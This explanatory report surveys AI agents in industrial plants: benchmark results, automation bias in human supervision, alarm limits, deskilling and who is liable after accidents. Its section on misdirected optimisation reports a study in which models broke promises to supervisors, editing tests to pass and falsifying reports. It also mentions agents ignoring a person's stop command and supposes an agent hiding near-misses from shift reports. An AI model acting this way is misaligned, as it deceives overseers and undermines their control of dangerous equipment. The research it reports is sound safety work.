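*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a language-model assistant connected to a real test plant that dries air for industrial use. Each setpoint change must stay within absolute limits, a maximum step size and a maximum total change per hour, and there is a waiting time between changes. The software then reads the new value back and records the command. Such limits would have slowed the mistake with the leaking drum, giving an operator more time to notice it, but they would not have identified it as a mistake.

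### Code for industrial controllers

Controllers that follow fixed logic are one of the main safeguards against a bad command from an agent. If a language model writes that logic, its mistakes can weaken the safeguard.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, asked six models to write programs for 100 simulated tasks, such as positioning a table or moving parts between machines. They ran each program under several conditions, 473 cases in all. The easy tasks involve one basic function, while the hard ones involve independent jobs that share equipment. Combining the results for the two types of task gives these success rates:

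| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 14% |

In a typical mistake, the program closes a gripper on a part, waits a fixed time and starts the lift that raises it, when it should wait for a sensor to confirm the grip. If the gripper closes a little more slowly than usual, the lift leaves the part behind.

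The researchers counted safety violations separately, because a program can finish its task and still break a safety rule. On the hard tasks, between 32 and 75 per cent of the cases that ran broke at least one rule, depending on the model and the type of task. Of the cases where GPT-5.5's program passed a simple check of its format and connections, 37 per cent still failed the task or broke a safety rule.

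*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for 301 smaller programs. Across eight models and several ways of using them, 84 per cent of programs compiled, meaning they were valid code, but only 72 per cent gave the right output on every scan, which is one round of reading inputs and updating outputs. When models wrote the code in a single attempt, the success rate fell from 87 per cent for the shortest programs to 49 per cent for the longest.

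Many faults lasted only a few scans. In a sample of 157 faulty programs, checking only the final scan would have missed 98, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. An engineer who watches a machine finish its cycle correctly could therefore approve a program that briefly switches on the wrong output.

Language models can write tests for their own code, but the tests may contain the same mistake as the code. In *PLCWorld*, one system wrote a program to pass a part to a receiver, along with formal checks. Both required the receiver to confirm receipt before the gripper let go, but the receiver could confirm only afterward. The program passed its checks and then waited forever. A shared mistake like this is a common-cause failure, and it may also explain why review by the same model helped so little with the chemical plant.

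Models in the *PLCWorld* comparison had one attempt and could not use tools or see their program run. Four software agents built on GPT-5.5, which could test and revise their work, showed no consistent improvement, though their budgets were limited. Chen and colleagues raised the success rate from 75 to 83 per cent with a method that generates several programs, repairs those that don't compile and chooses one by running tests.

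### Robots near people

Robot makers are also trying vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested whether three of these models could tell from camera views if a robot was safely clear, touching something or about to hit it. The highest Macro-F1 score on either of the study's two tasks was 56 per cent. Macro-F1 reflects both missed cases and false alarms, averaged across the categories, so it does not show how many collisions a model would miss, but 56 per cent is far too low for a model to replace a safety scanner.

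The models were worse at recognising contact with the surroundings than at recognising a risk to a person, and adding depth information did not reliably help. A scanner measures distance directly, without interpreting the scene.

*EmbodiSafety* (2026) covers a wider range of decisions, with 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces, industrial sites and public places. Sixteen models had to explain the risk in a scene and choose what the robot should do next. In about a third of the tasks, the danger developed while the robot was working. As performance improved, models more often handed over to a person too early. In a factory, this could send more people into the robot's cell, and many of the accidents with conventional robots happened when people were inside the cell.

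*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 94 kinds of risk. Its industrial tier covers eight sectors, including healthcare, finance and education, and only one of the eight is industry and infrastructure. The tier deals with risks such as privacy breaches, misuse and disinformation, so a high score on it is little evidence that a model can run a machine.

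Nearly all the models did well on this tier but worse on the tests of robots and autonomous agents. In some agent tasks, models kept pursuing their goal even after a person intervened with a command, which would be a serious fault in any system connected to a conveyor or crane. Deliberate attempts to get round the models' safety training also changed the ranking considerably, because some models that had seemed safe became much less so while others held up well.

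### Error, drift and misdirected optimisation

When an agent gives a forecast for a chiller that is switched off, the error is plain because the forecast is wrong from the start. Drift and optimisation for the wrong goal are harder to find with a single test.

*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts breakdowns of an industrial press up to a month ahead. The model was trained on three years of readings, including oil pressure and motor speed. If the factory later fitted a pump that ran at a different pressure, the model could drift, flagging normal operation as a fault or missing a real one.

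None of the tests above followed a model through months of changes like this, but Vyas and Mercangöz warn that scores may differ in the next version of their simulator. That version alters the range of one steam valve and some setpoint limits, and factories make changes of that size all the time.

Misdirected optimisation is different because the model may be doing exactly what its score rewards. For example, the resin plant's optimiser runs the reactor just below the trip temperature, and improving its accuracy would make it better at using up the safety margin.

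Language models can develop a related problem during reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model has learned.

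In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of OpenAI's o3 on made-up documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other's described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish.

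| Stage of o3's training | Broke its promise: grader rewards completion | Broke its promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. It broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, close to the rate before it saw any of the documents, so breaking the promise was its normal behaviour. The pattern was similar when the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports.

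This result applies only partly to a plant. The resin plant's optimiser can run the reactor too hot just by following its scoring formula, without any concept of a grader. An agent built on a language model might also work out from a dashboard that managers judge it on tonnes per day, and favour output despite instructions to keep a temperature margin. Interlocks would still stop the reactor at the trip point, but the agent could trigger them more often. If it also wrote the shift reports, it could leave out how close the reactor had come to the trip point.

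Nobody has shown that industrial agents do this. The versions of o3 in the study had no safety training and came from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming tasks. The study is a good reason to test for the behaviour, but it doesn't show how common it would be in factories. Engineers could adapt the method by telling one copy of an agent that the site scores output and another that the site scores temperature margin, then comparing the setpoints they choose. Telling the agents might not be enough, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised such information as a test.

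### Fine-tuned, compressed and small models

Firms that want their own model often fine-tune an open-weight one on company data and compress it to run on a local computer. None of these industrial tests compared a model's safety before and after those steps.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning chatbots on ordinary, harmless data could weaken their refusals of dangerous requests. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that compressing a model by storing its numbers in four bits largely preserved its trustworthiness, but compressing it by removing half of its connections did not.

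Refusing dangerous requests is only a small part of what a plant needs from an AI model. A maintenance agent should also report when data are missing, and a control agent should stop when told to. Fine-tuning could weaken some of these behaviors without affecting others, so a firm would have to test each one on the final model.

The reward used in fine-tuning can also make a model adapt more to what it has learned its grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. The training rewarded the model whenever its code passed the tests, and the model learned to edit the tests. Its coding style shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards what it had learned the grader preferred, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training increased the shift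 in another open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to only 15. A firm that fine-tunes a model on a plant's production score could accidentally cause a similar change, and the size of the change would be hard to predict.

Specialised training can also make a model less safe, even when a skilled developer does it. Tong and colleagues found that a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 optimised for long reasoning was less safe than the base model on several measures.

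Small models are less capable. In the maintenance tests, a Granite model with 8 billion parameters completed 15 of 20 requests about sensor data but only 2 of 36 about work orders. In the chemical plant, Llama 3.2 3B did nothing when a single pump failed, although it only needed to start the spare. When fixed rules checked its proposals, it started the spare within two and a half minutes. The rules required the model to list its evidence and the steps of the procedure, and filling in that record may have guided it to the right command. A factory with modest hardware might therefore gain more from requiring a well-designed record than from using a slightly larger model.

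### Which failures better models would remove

The models in these tests differ from most AI in factories. Much of the AI that plants have installed recognises images or predicts breakdowns, and Ren and colleagues found that many industrial agents still follow predefined workflows. The agents in the tests had more freedom, so the tests show what might go wrong as firms hand over more decisions to AI, but not how well today's factory systems work.

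Accuracy figures for the more common models can also mislead, because when accuracy is high, a small drop can mean many times more errors. Chigullapally and colleagues report that a fault detector for rotating machines was right 99.98 per cent of the time on one dataset and 98 per cent on another. Its error rate on the second dataset was 100 times its error rate on the first.

The tests also omit the strongest public models of late 2026, so they understate what the best current systems can do. The jump from GPT-4o's 9 per cent on easy controller tasks to Gemini 3.8 Flash's 97 per cent shows how quickly plain errors can disappear. Many of the failures on hard tasks will probably disappear too. Factories won't all benefit at once, because many will keep small local models or software that nobody has updated since it was approved.

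Drift should become easier to manage if better models detect changes in a plant, but they can detect only changes that appear in their data.

Misdirected optimisation may not decrease as models become more capable. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. A more capable agent is more likely to find better ways to run the reactor, but also to find gaps in how managers measure its performance.

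### What a simulator cannot show

Simulators let researchers cause leaks and failures that would be too dangerous in a real plant. But Chigullapally and colleagues note that a robot arm may work perfectly in simulation and still grip objects incorrectly on a factory floor. *PLCWorld* does not model contact forces or bending parts, and nobody has compared its simulated machines with measurements from real ones.

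The simulated chemical plant makes the agents' task easier in other ways. Its interlocks always read the true temperature and pressure, even when the ordinary sensors are wrong, so a shared faulty thermometer could never disable them. The simulation that checks an agent's proposals is also an exact copy of the plant. A real plant's model would be out of date in places, so a proposal that looks safe in the model might not be safe in the plant.

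The number of cases is also small. A perfect score on 473 independent cases would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 160. The warehouse truck, by contrast, needed 30 million hours of testing.

These simulations also don't include people. In a real plant, a manager might move a sensor to keep production going, or an operator might approve an agent's hundredth suggestion without reading it because the first 99 were correct.

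## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Many plans for industrial AI rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes, either by approving its proposals or by watching it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Psychologists studied this job decades before language models existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why it is harder than it looks, drawing on process plants and cockpits.

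Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which usually leaves the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder. Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, and somebody has to notice if they stop working. FirstEnergy's operators failed to notice this in the 2003 blackout. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

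Checking the computer's decisions is no easier. If a firm installed an optimiser because it handles more variables than a person can, the operator cannot repeat its calculations in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skill and knowledge of the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no such preparation, and the system may have masked the fault. If the resin reactor's cooling pipes slowly clog, the controller opens the cooling valve further, and the temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open. The operator then takes over a reactor with no spare cooling. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training,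 because their operators get so little practice.

### When the automation is usually right

Bainbridge's paper was mostly argument. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of that argument in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), with 40 people using a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

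For some participants, the automated routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it detected about seven in eight malfunctions) or low (just over half). For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Over four half-hour sessions, participants with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions the routine missed, while those with changing reliability caught roughly four-fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

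When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well whether or not the automation's reliability changed. This suggests that a dedicated inspector is a much better safeguard than an operator who also has other work to do. But the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could stay attentive, so they don't show how an inspector would perform at the end of a shift.

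Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or lack of output, without checking. An operator shows it by following a wrong recommendation, or by assuming that pipes are sound because a leak-detection camera has raised no alarm. Most recent experiments with AI test only whether people follow wrong recommendations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. Many factory approval screens probably also make it harder to reject a suggestion than to accept it. If accepting a new setpoint takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, operators will accept some setpoints they doubt.

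People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. The rate of switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice was 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. Both groups dismissed correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. A plant that trains its operators only to be suspicious of AI could therefore lose more from ignored warnings than it gains from avoiding bad advice.

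*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) is the recent experiment closest to a real control room. In it, 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults. One group had an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed the steps to recover. In the two simpler faults, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same displays but no AI. In the hardest fault, which set off a flood of alarms while the reactor was at risk of overheating, the AI made no clear difference to the outcome.

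Each group had only about 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit in the hardest fault. It also wasn't designed to test what happens when the AI is wrong. It is good evidence that correct advice helps inexperienced operators with simple problems, although they need less help with these than with harder ones.

### People without automation also miss hazards

Poor supervision of an AI system is an argument against installing it only if people do better on their own, and often they don't. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. No automation was involved, and the tools were no harder to see when they were rare.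 A worker who walks along a conveyor every day looking for a crack that appears twice a year has the same difficulty.

Bainbridge similarly conceded that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they are controlling but may miss changes in the others. Bainbridge also cites simulator work in which people did better by hand when they had a single control loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit.

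Suppose an unaided operator misses 20 per cent of leaks and a camera model misses 5 per cent. If the operator becomes complacent and catches only a third of the leaks that the camera misses, about 3.3 per cent of leaks go unnoticed, a sixth of what the operator would miss alone. But an engineer who assumed that the two would fail independently would have multiplied 5 per cent by 20 per cent and expected to miss 1 per cent. The plant is safer than before, but it misses more than three times as many leaks as the engineer expected, which matters if the firm has used the expected improvement to justify removing another safeguard.

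### Milford Haven and the limits on alarms

On 24 July 1994 an explosion wrecked part of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A thunderstorm that morning had upset several units, and a valve stuck shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid hydrocarbons built up behind it and overflowed into the flare system, where a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes. According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours. In the last 11 minutes there were 275, or one every two to three seconds. Some of them pointed to the real problem, but the operators had no practical way to identify those.

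Explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people on 25 September 1998. Well before then, operators were routinely ignoring the plant's alarms. HPOG, a group concerned with human performance in the oil and gas industry, reports that the plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident.

Industry guidance now limits how many alarms one person should receive. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the limits from American and international standards and from an earlier edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), an engineering association's guide:

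| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood begins when there are more than about ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when there are fewer than five in ten minutes. The target average is so low because an operator needs roughly ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process respond. The final alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times the flood threshold. The IChemE Safety Centre also recommends giving only about 5 per cent of alarms high priority, since operators can't use priority to decide which alarms to handle first if most alarms have the same one.

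An AI detector can use up most of this allowance even if it is very accurate. Suppose a detector makes 10,000 checks a day and one of them involves a real hazard. It catches 99 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe checks:

True alarms: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1 a day

False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 a day

An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right about 99 per cent of the time. The whole console should have no more than one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. This detector alone uses 70 per cent of that limit, so a second one like it would exceed it. The vendor would have to make false alarms a hundred times rarer to bring them down to one for each true alarm. CISA lists this extra load on operators as a risk of AI in plants, because false alarms distract them and can lead to further mistakes.

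Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. This can still be worthwhile if operators then act on more of the real alarms. For example, if operators act on 80 per cent of real alarms from the original detector, they deal with 79 per cent of all hazards. If a stricter version catches only 90 per cent of hazards but operators act on 95 per cent of its real alarms, they deal with about 86 per cent. These response rates are invented, and a plant would have to measure its own.

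Safety engineers already limit how much they rely on an operator's response to an alarm. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets a plant assume that an alarm and the person who answers it reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten. To claim more, the plant has to manage the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system. Even a factor of ten requires the alarm and the operator together to deal with at least nine in ten real hazards, which is difficult when the operator has dismissed a hundred false alarms in the past day.

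### One operator and many units

Firms save the most on labour when one person can supervise many machines. Suppose each driverless truck needs an operator's help once an hour, for instance to check whether an object in its path is a pallet, and each request takes the operator two minutes. Twenty trucks would then take up 40 minutes of the operator's hour, and thirty would take up all of it.

The operator runs into trouble well before thirty, because some requests arrive together. If requests come at random and trucks keep asking at the same rate while others wait, the standard queueing formula gives these averages:

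| Trucks | Share of the operator's time | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

A nine-minute wait may be acceptable for a truck stopped in an empty aisle, but it would have been too long for Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated chemical plant, which tripped about seven minutes after a pump failed.

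Real requests also don't arrive at random. If heavy rain makes all 20 trucks request help at once, the last one waits 38 minutes, and the operator is likely to hurry through the first 19. The assumed two minutes per request is optimistic too, because Bainbridge thought people needed longer than that to get a feel for a process they hadn't been controlling.

The calculation covers only the problems that a truck's software detects. If the software classifies a kneeling person as a pallet, it sends no request for help, so the operator has to spot the error without an alert. With 20 trucks, the operator has 20 minutes an hour left for this, or one minute per truck, and the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people with other work to do will miss many such failures. Requiring a person to approve every action makes the staffing problem worse, since the number of approvals grows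 with the number of machines.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge expected operators to lose their skill at manual control through lack of practice. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only watched for years may control the process like a beginner. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

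The clearest measurement of skill loss from AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Within months of its introduction, the rate in examinations carried out without the AI had fallen to 22.4 per cent. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

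Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems turned off. Their hand-flying was mostly sound, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The equivalent in a plant would be an operator who can still adjust a valve smoothly but has trouble working out which one to adjust.

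Neither study measured plant operators. CISA warns that operators could also lose the ability to run equipment manually, but it presents this as a risk to manage, not a measured effect. The loss could be larger in a plant, because an endoscopist examines patients every day while a control-room operator might go a year without handling a serious fault. It would also be harder to detect, because a plant has no daily equivalent of the adenoma count.

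### Remedies that researchers have tested

Changing the automation's reliability every ten minutes kept people alert in the 1993 experiment, but no plant would deliberately make its leak camera less reliable for part of each hour. The finding is more useful as a warning that supervisors are likely to be least attentive when an AI system has performed steadily for months.

Planted faults are a more practical way to keep people alert. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. In laboratory work published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searches with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. A plant could insert recorded leaks into the camera's feed in the same way. If operators caught 12 of 20 of these leaks in a month, the plant would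 also have an estimate of how well its supervision works, which it otherwise lacks.

Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because people still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too. A plant can reduce this risk by inserting test images for the operator to assess, without altering the model's output. It also has to make sure that nobody shuts down a reactor because of a leak that appears only in a test image.

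Better displays have had mixed results. In the formaldehyde experiment, Amazu and colleagues found that filtering out less important alarms significantly reduced errors in the alarm flood, where the AI advice had no clear effect. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen sped up responses to the simplest fault but changed little else. These results give a plant with a limited budget a reason to fix its alarm system before buying an AI adviser, though one experiment with students is weak evidence for a general rule.

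Manual practice helps people monitor automation as well as take over from it. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) gave a monitoring task back to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session. The participants caught more of the automation's failures after it resumed. Bainbridge had similarly proposed that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or train on simulators where that would be too dangerous. Because simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, Bainbridge recommended using them to teach general problem-solving instead of set responses.

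The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also recommends giving users accurate expectations of a system and making them think slowly and deliberately. For example, the software could ask operators for their own diagnosis before it shows the model's. But an overloaded operator doesn't have time for this. If it lengthens each truck's request from two minutes to three, requests from 20 trucks take up the operator's whole hour.

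### How well students stand in for operators

Most of these experiments probably exaggerate automation bias, because the participants had never run a plant and faced no consequences for mistakes. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks like their real work, and three other studies with a similar design found only weak signs of it.

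Laboratories also make supervision easier in some ways. Participants in the 1993 experiment saw malfunctions every few minutes over a few sessions, while a plant operator may wait months for a failure, which may come at four in the morning after hundreds of correct recommendations. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, since the operators at Milford Haven were professionals, as were the Guizhou inspectors who overlooked obvious anomalies at the Yangjiazhai mine. The laboratory percentages are therefore poor estimates for any particular control room, although the conditions that made people miss failures, such as competing tasks and rare faults, are common in industry.

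Plants could get better estimates from records they already keep. Control systems log when operators acknowledge an alarm, open a display or change a setting, but Amazu and colleagues note that companies rarely analyse these logs. A firm could compare its logs from before and after it installed an AI adviser to see whether operators still opened the pressure display before accepting a recommendation, or had started to accept recommendations within two seconds.

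## Who is held responsible after an accident

A log showing that an operator accepted a recommendation within two seconds can be used as evidence in court. Suppose a crooked drum stops the stacking robot at the resin plant, and a contractor's worker goes into the cell to straighten it. An AI scheduler that is behind on a rush order sends a restart command. The shift operator has ten seconds to cancel the command on a screen but is busy with another alarm, so the robot restarts and kills the worker.

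At least seven parties played a part in this death. A developer released a language model with open weights, a vendor built the scheduler on it, and a manufacturer made the robot. An integrator, the firm that combines robots, control software and AI models at a customer's site, gave the scheduler permission to restart the cell. The plant's managers fine-tuned the model on its production data, the operator missed the screen, and a provincial official had set the plant a target for using AI. Which of them goes to prison or pays compensation depends largely on the country.

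### Prosecuting the chief executive in South Korea

South Korea has a law aimed directly at senior managers. Under the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act*, published in English translation by the state research institute KLRI, courts can punish business owners, responsible managers, public officials and companies when a breach of their safety duties leads to casualties. After a death, an individual faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000), and a company faces a fine of up to 5 billion won. The Act also protects contractors' workers, so the resin plant's chief executive would be an obvious suspect.

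Prosecutors would have to prove that the chief executive failed to set up the safety management the Act requires, that people on site therefore failed to take precautions, and that the worker died as a result. They could do this without showing that the executive knew about the restart.

The Supreme Court clarified these duties on 20 October 2026, in a case about a fire that killed 23 people at the lithium battery maker Aricell. It defined the responsible manager as whoever actually runs the whole business and has the final say over its organisation, staff and budget, regardless of job title (최, 2026, *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정*). The court upheld a four-year prison sentence for the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan. Aricell had rules in writing and a plan for risk assessment, but the court held them inadequate because they ignored the specific dangers of lithium.

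A prosecutor could use the same argument against the resin plant if its risk assessment covered the robot but the plant didn't revise it when it added the scheduler. Earlier incidents would strengthen the case. Aricell had three battery explosions between November 2021 and March 2022 and, according to prosecutors, never treated them as a hazard to correct. A plant that had ignored several unexpected restarts would be in a similar position.

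A chief executive can sometimes avoid liability by giving real authority to a chief safety officer. *중대재해처벌법상 ‘경영책임자등’의 범위에 관한 판례 분석* (2026), a study of 53 lower-court rulings up to July 2025, found none that treated such an officer as the responsible manager. The first such ruling came that December, in a case about the death of a worker on a lifting platform at a warehouse construction site, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *중대재해처벌법 위반사건에서 대표이사가 아닌 안전보건최고책임자(CSO)를 경영책임자로 보아 대표이사에게 무죄를 선고한 첫 판결* (2026). But the Supreme Court has since held that chief executives remain responsible for matters that only they can decide. If a safety officer asked for the scheduler to be disconnected and only the chief executive could approve the resulting loss of output, the officer's title would be a weak defence for the chief executive.

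People above the chief executive are harder to convict. In February 2026 a court acquitted the chairman of Sampyo Industries over a quarry collapse because prosecutors had not proved that he ordered the dangerous digging method. Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions* reports that a separate chief executive ran the company's safety organisation and budget, and that prosecutors have appealed. By the court's reasoning, a chairman who told every subsidiary to adopt AI would be hard to convict without evidence linking that instruction to the robot involved in an accident.

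The Act originally exempted workplaces with fewer than 50 workers, but since January 2024 it has applied to those with five or more. In *2025도15060* (2026), the Supreme Court (대법원) rejected a factory's argument that it had been too small for the Act to apply.

Convictions are common, but long prison terms are rare. The first 22 rulings, up to August 2024, were all convictions, yet only three chief executives went to prison, according to Asia Business Daily's *86% of CEOs Violating the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Receive Suspended Sentences*. Courts still suspend about nine in ten of the prison terms they impose at first instance, according to *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* (장, 2026). The labour ministry also publishes the names of offenders' workplaces. *중대재해 사업장 37곳 공표…일광폴리머·영풍 석포제련소 포함* (양, 2026) counts 37 workplaces in cases where sentences became final in the first half of 2026.

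The death at the food factory in Goseong, where staff restarted a palletiser while a worker was inside, may become a close precedent. The Act applies to the site, and the labour ministry planned to investigate whether the company broke it, according to 설.

### Suing the suppliers in the European Union

In the EU, the worker's family will soon find it easier to sue the companies that supplied the system. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies first sell or put into use after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, and manufacturers are liable whether or not they were careless.

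The family has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. If the family presents a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to hand over relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if they don't. It must also presume a defect if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The companies can try to rebut either presumption.

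The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, contains a rule that fits this accident closely. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself only if this doesn't create a hazardous situation. Operators must be able to check from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and enough time for people to get out or stop it. Van der Zwaan (2026), of the software-testing firm Solid Sands, says the January 2027 date has profound implications for manufacturers.

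If a cell sold after that date restarted without these protections, it would probably break the rule, so the family could rely on the presumption of a defect without explaining how the model reached its decision. The integrator would be an obvious defendant, because a firm that assembles several machines into one cell normally counts as the manufacturer of the whole cell.

The ten-second screen would not help the integrator much. The regulation directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, and the European Union gives a user's lack of concentration as an example of behaviour manufacturers should foresee. The operator's mistake would not reduce the compensation suppliers owe the dead worker's family, but the worker's own carelessness could.

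The family could claim the full amount from any liable supplier, and the suppliers would then divide the cost among themselves. But a small software vendor's contract with the integrator can bar the integrator from recovering its payment from the vendor, even if the scheduler caused the defect, though the family can still sue the vendor.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products to August 2028 and took machinery out of their direct scope. The European Commission must instead add similar requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Northern Ireland Assembly describes this as moving the requirements from one law to the other. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace accidents, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

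Even then, the scheduler might not count as high-risk. The new definition of a safety component covers parts whose failure endangers people, which seems to include software that can restart a robot. But under the regulation's preamble, AI intended only for automation or performance optimisation has no safety function. A vendor could describe its scheduler as a productivity tool, while the family's lawyers could cite the accident as evidence that its failure endangers people.

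Some suppliers also have a reason to sell early. For AI that remains directly under the Act, such as certain safety systems in electricity grids, the high-risk duties start in December 2027. A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit by then can keep selling the same design without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. This could leave thousands of new installations under the old rules.

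The EU leaves manslaughter law to its member states. French courts, for example, can convict a company, while German courts can convict only individuals. German authorities can still fine companies. Suing an employer is difficult in countries such as Germany, where compulsory accident insurance pays injured workers and largely protects employers from claims.

### Government inquiries in China

In China, a government inquiry would usually decide who was responsible before any trial. National rules class an accident that kills one person as "ordinary", and the county government normally investigates it. The inquiry team establishes the cause, names the people responsible and recommends punishments. Those named can include managers, workers and the officials who supervised the plant.

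China's Work Safety Law makes the head of a company primarily responsible for its safety. If the head's failure to carry out legal duties led to a death, the authorities can fine the head 40 per cent of the previous year's income. The company faces a fine of 300,000 to 1 million yuan (about $44,000 to $147,000). Prosecutors can also charge individuals whose breach of safety rules caused a death. The maximum sentence is usually three years in prison, or seven in especially serious cases.

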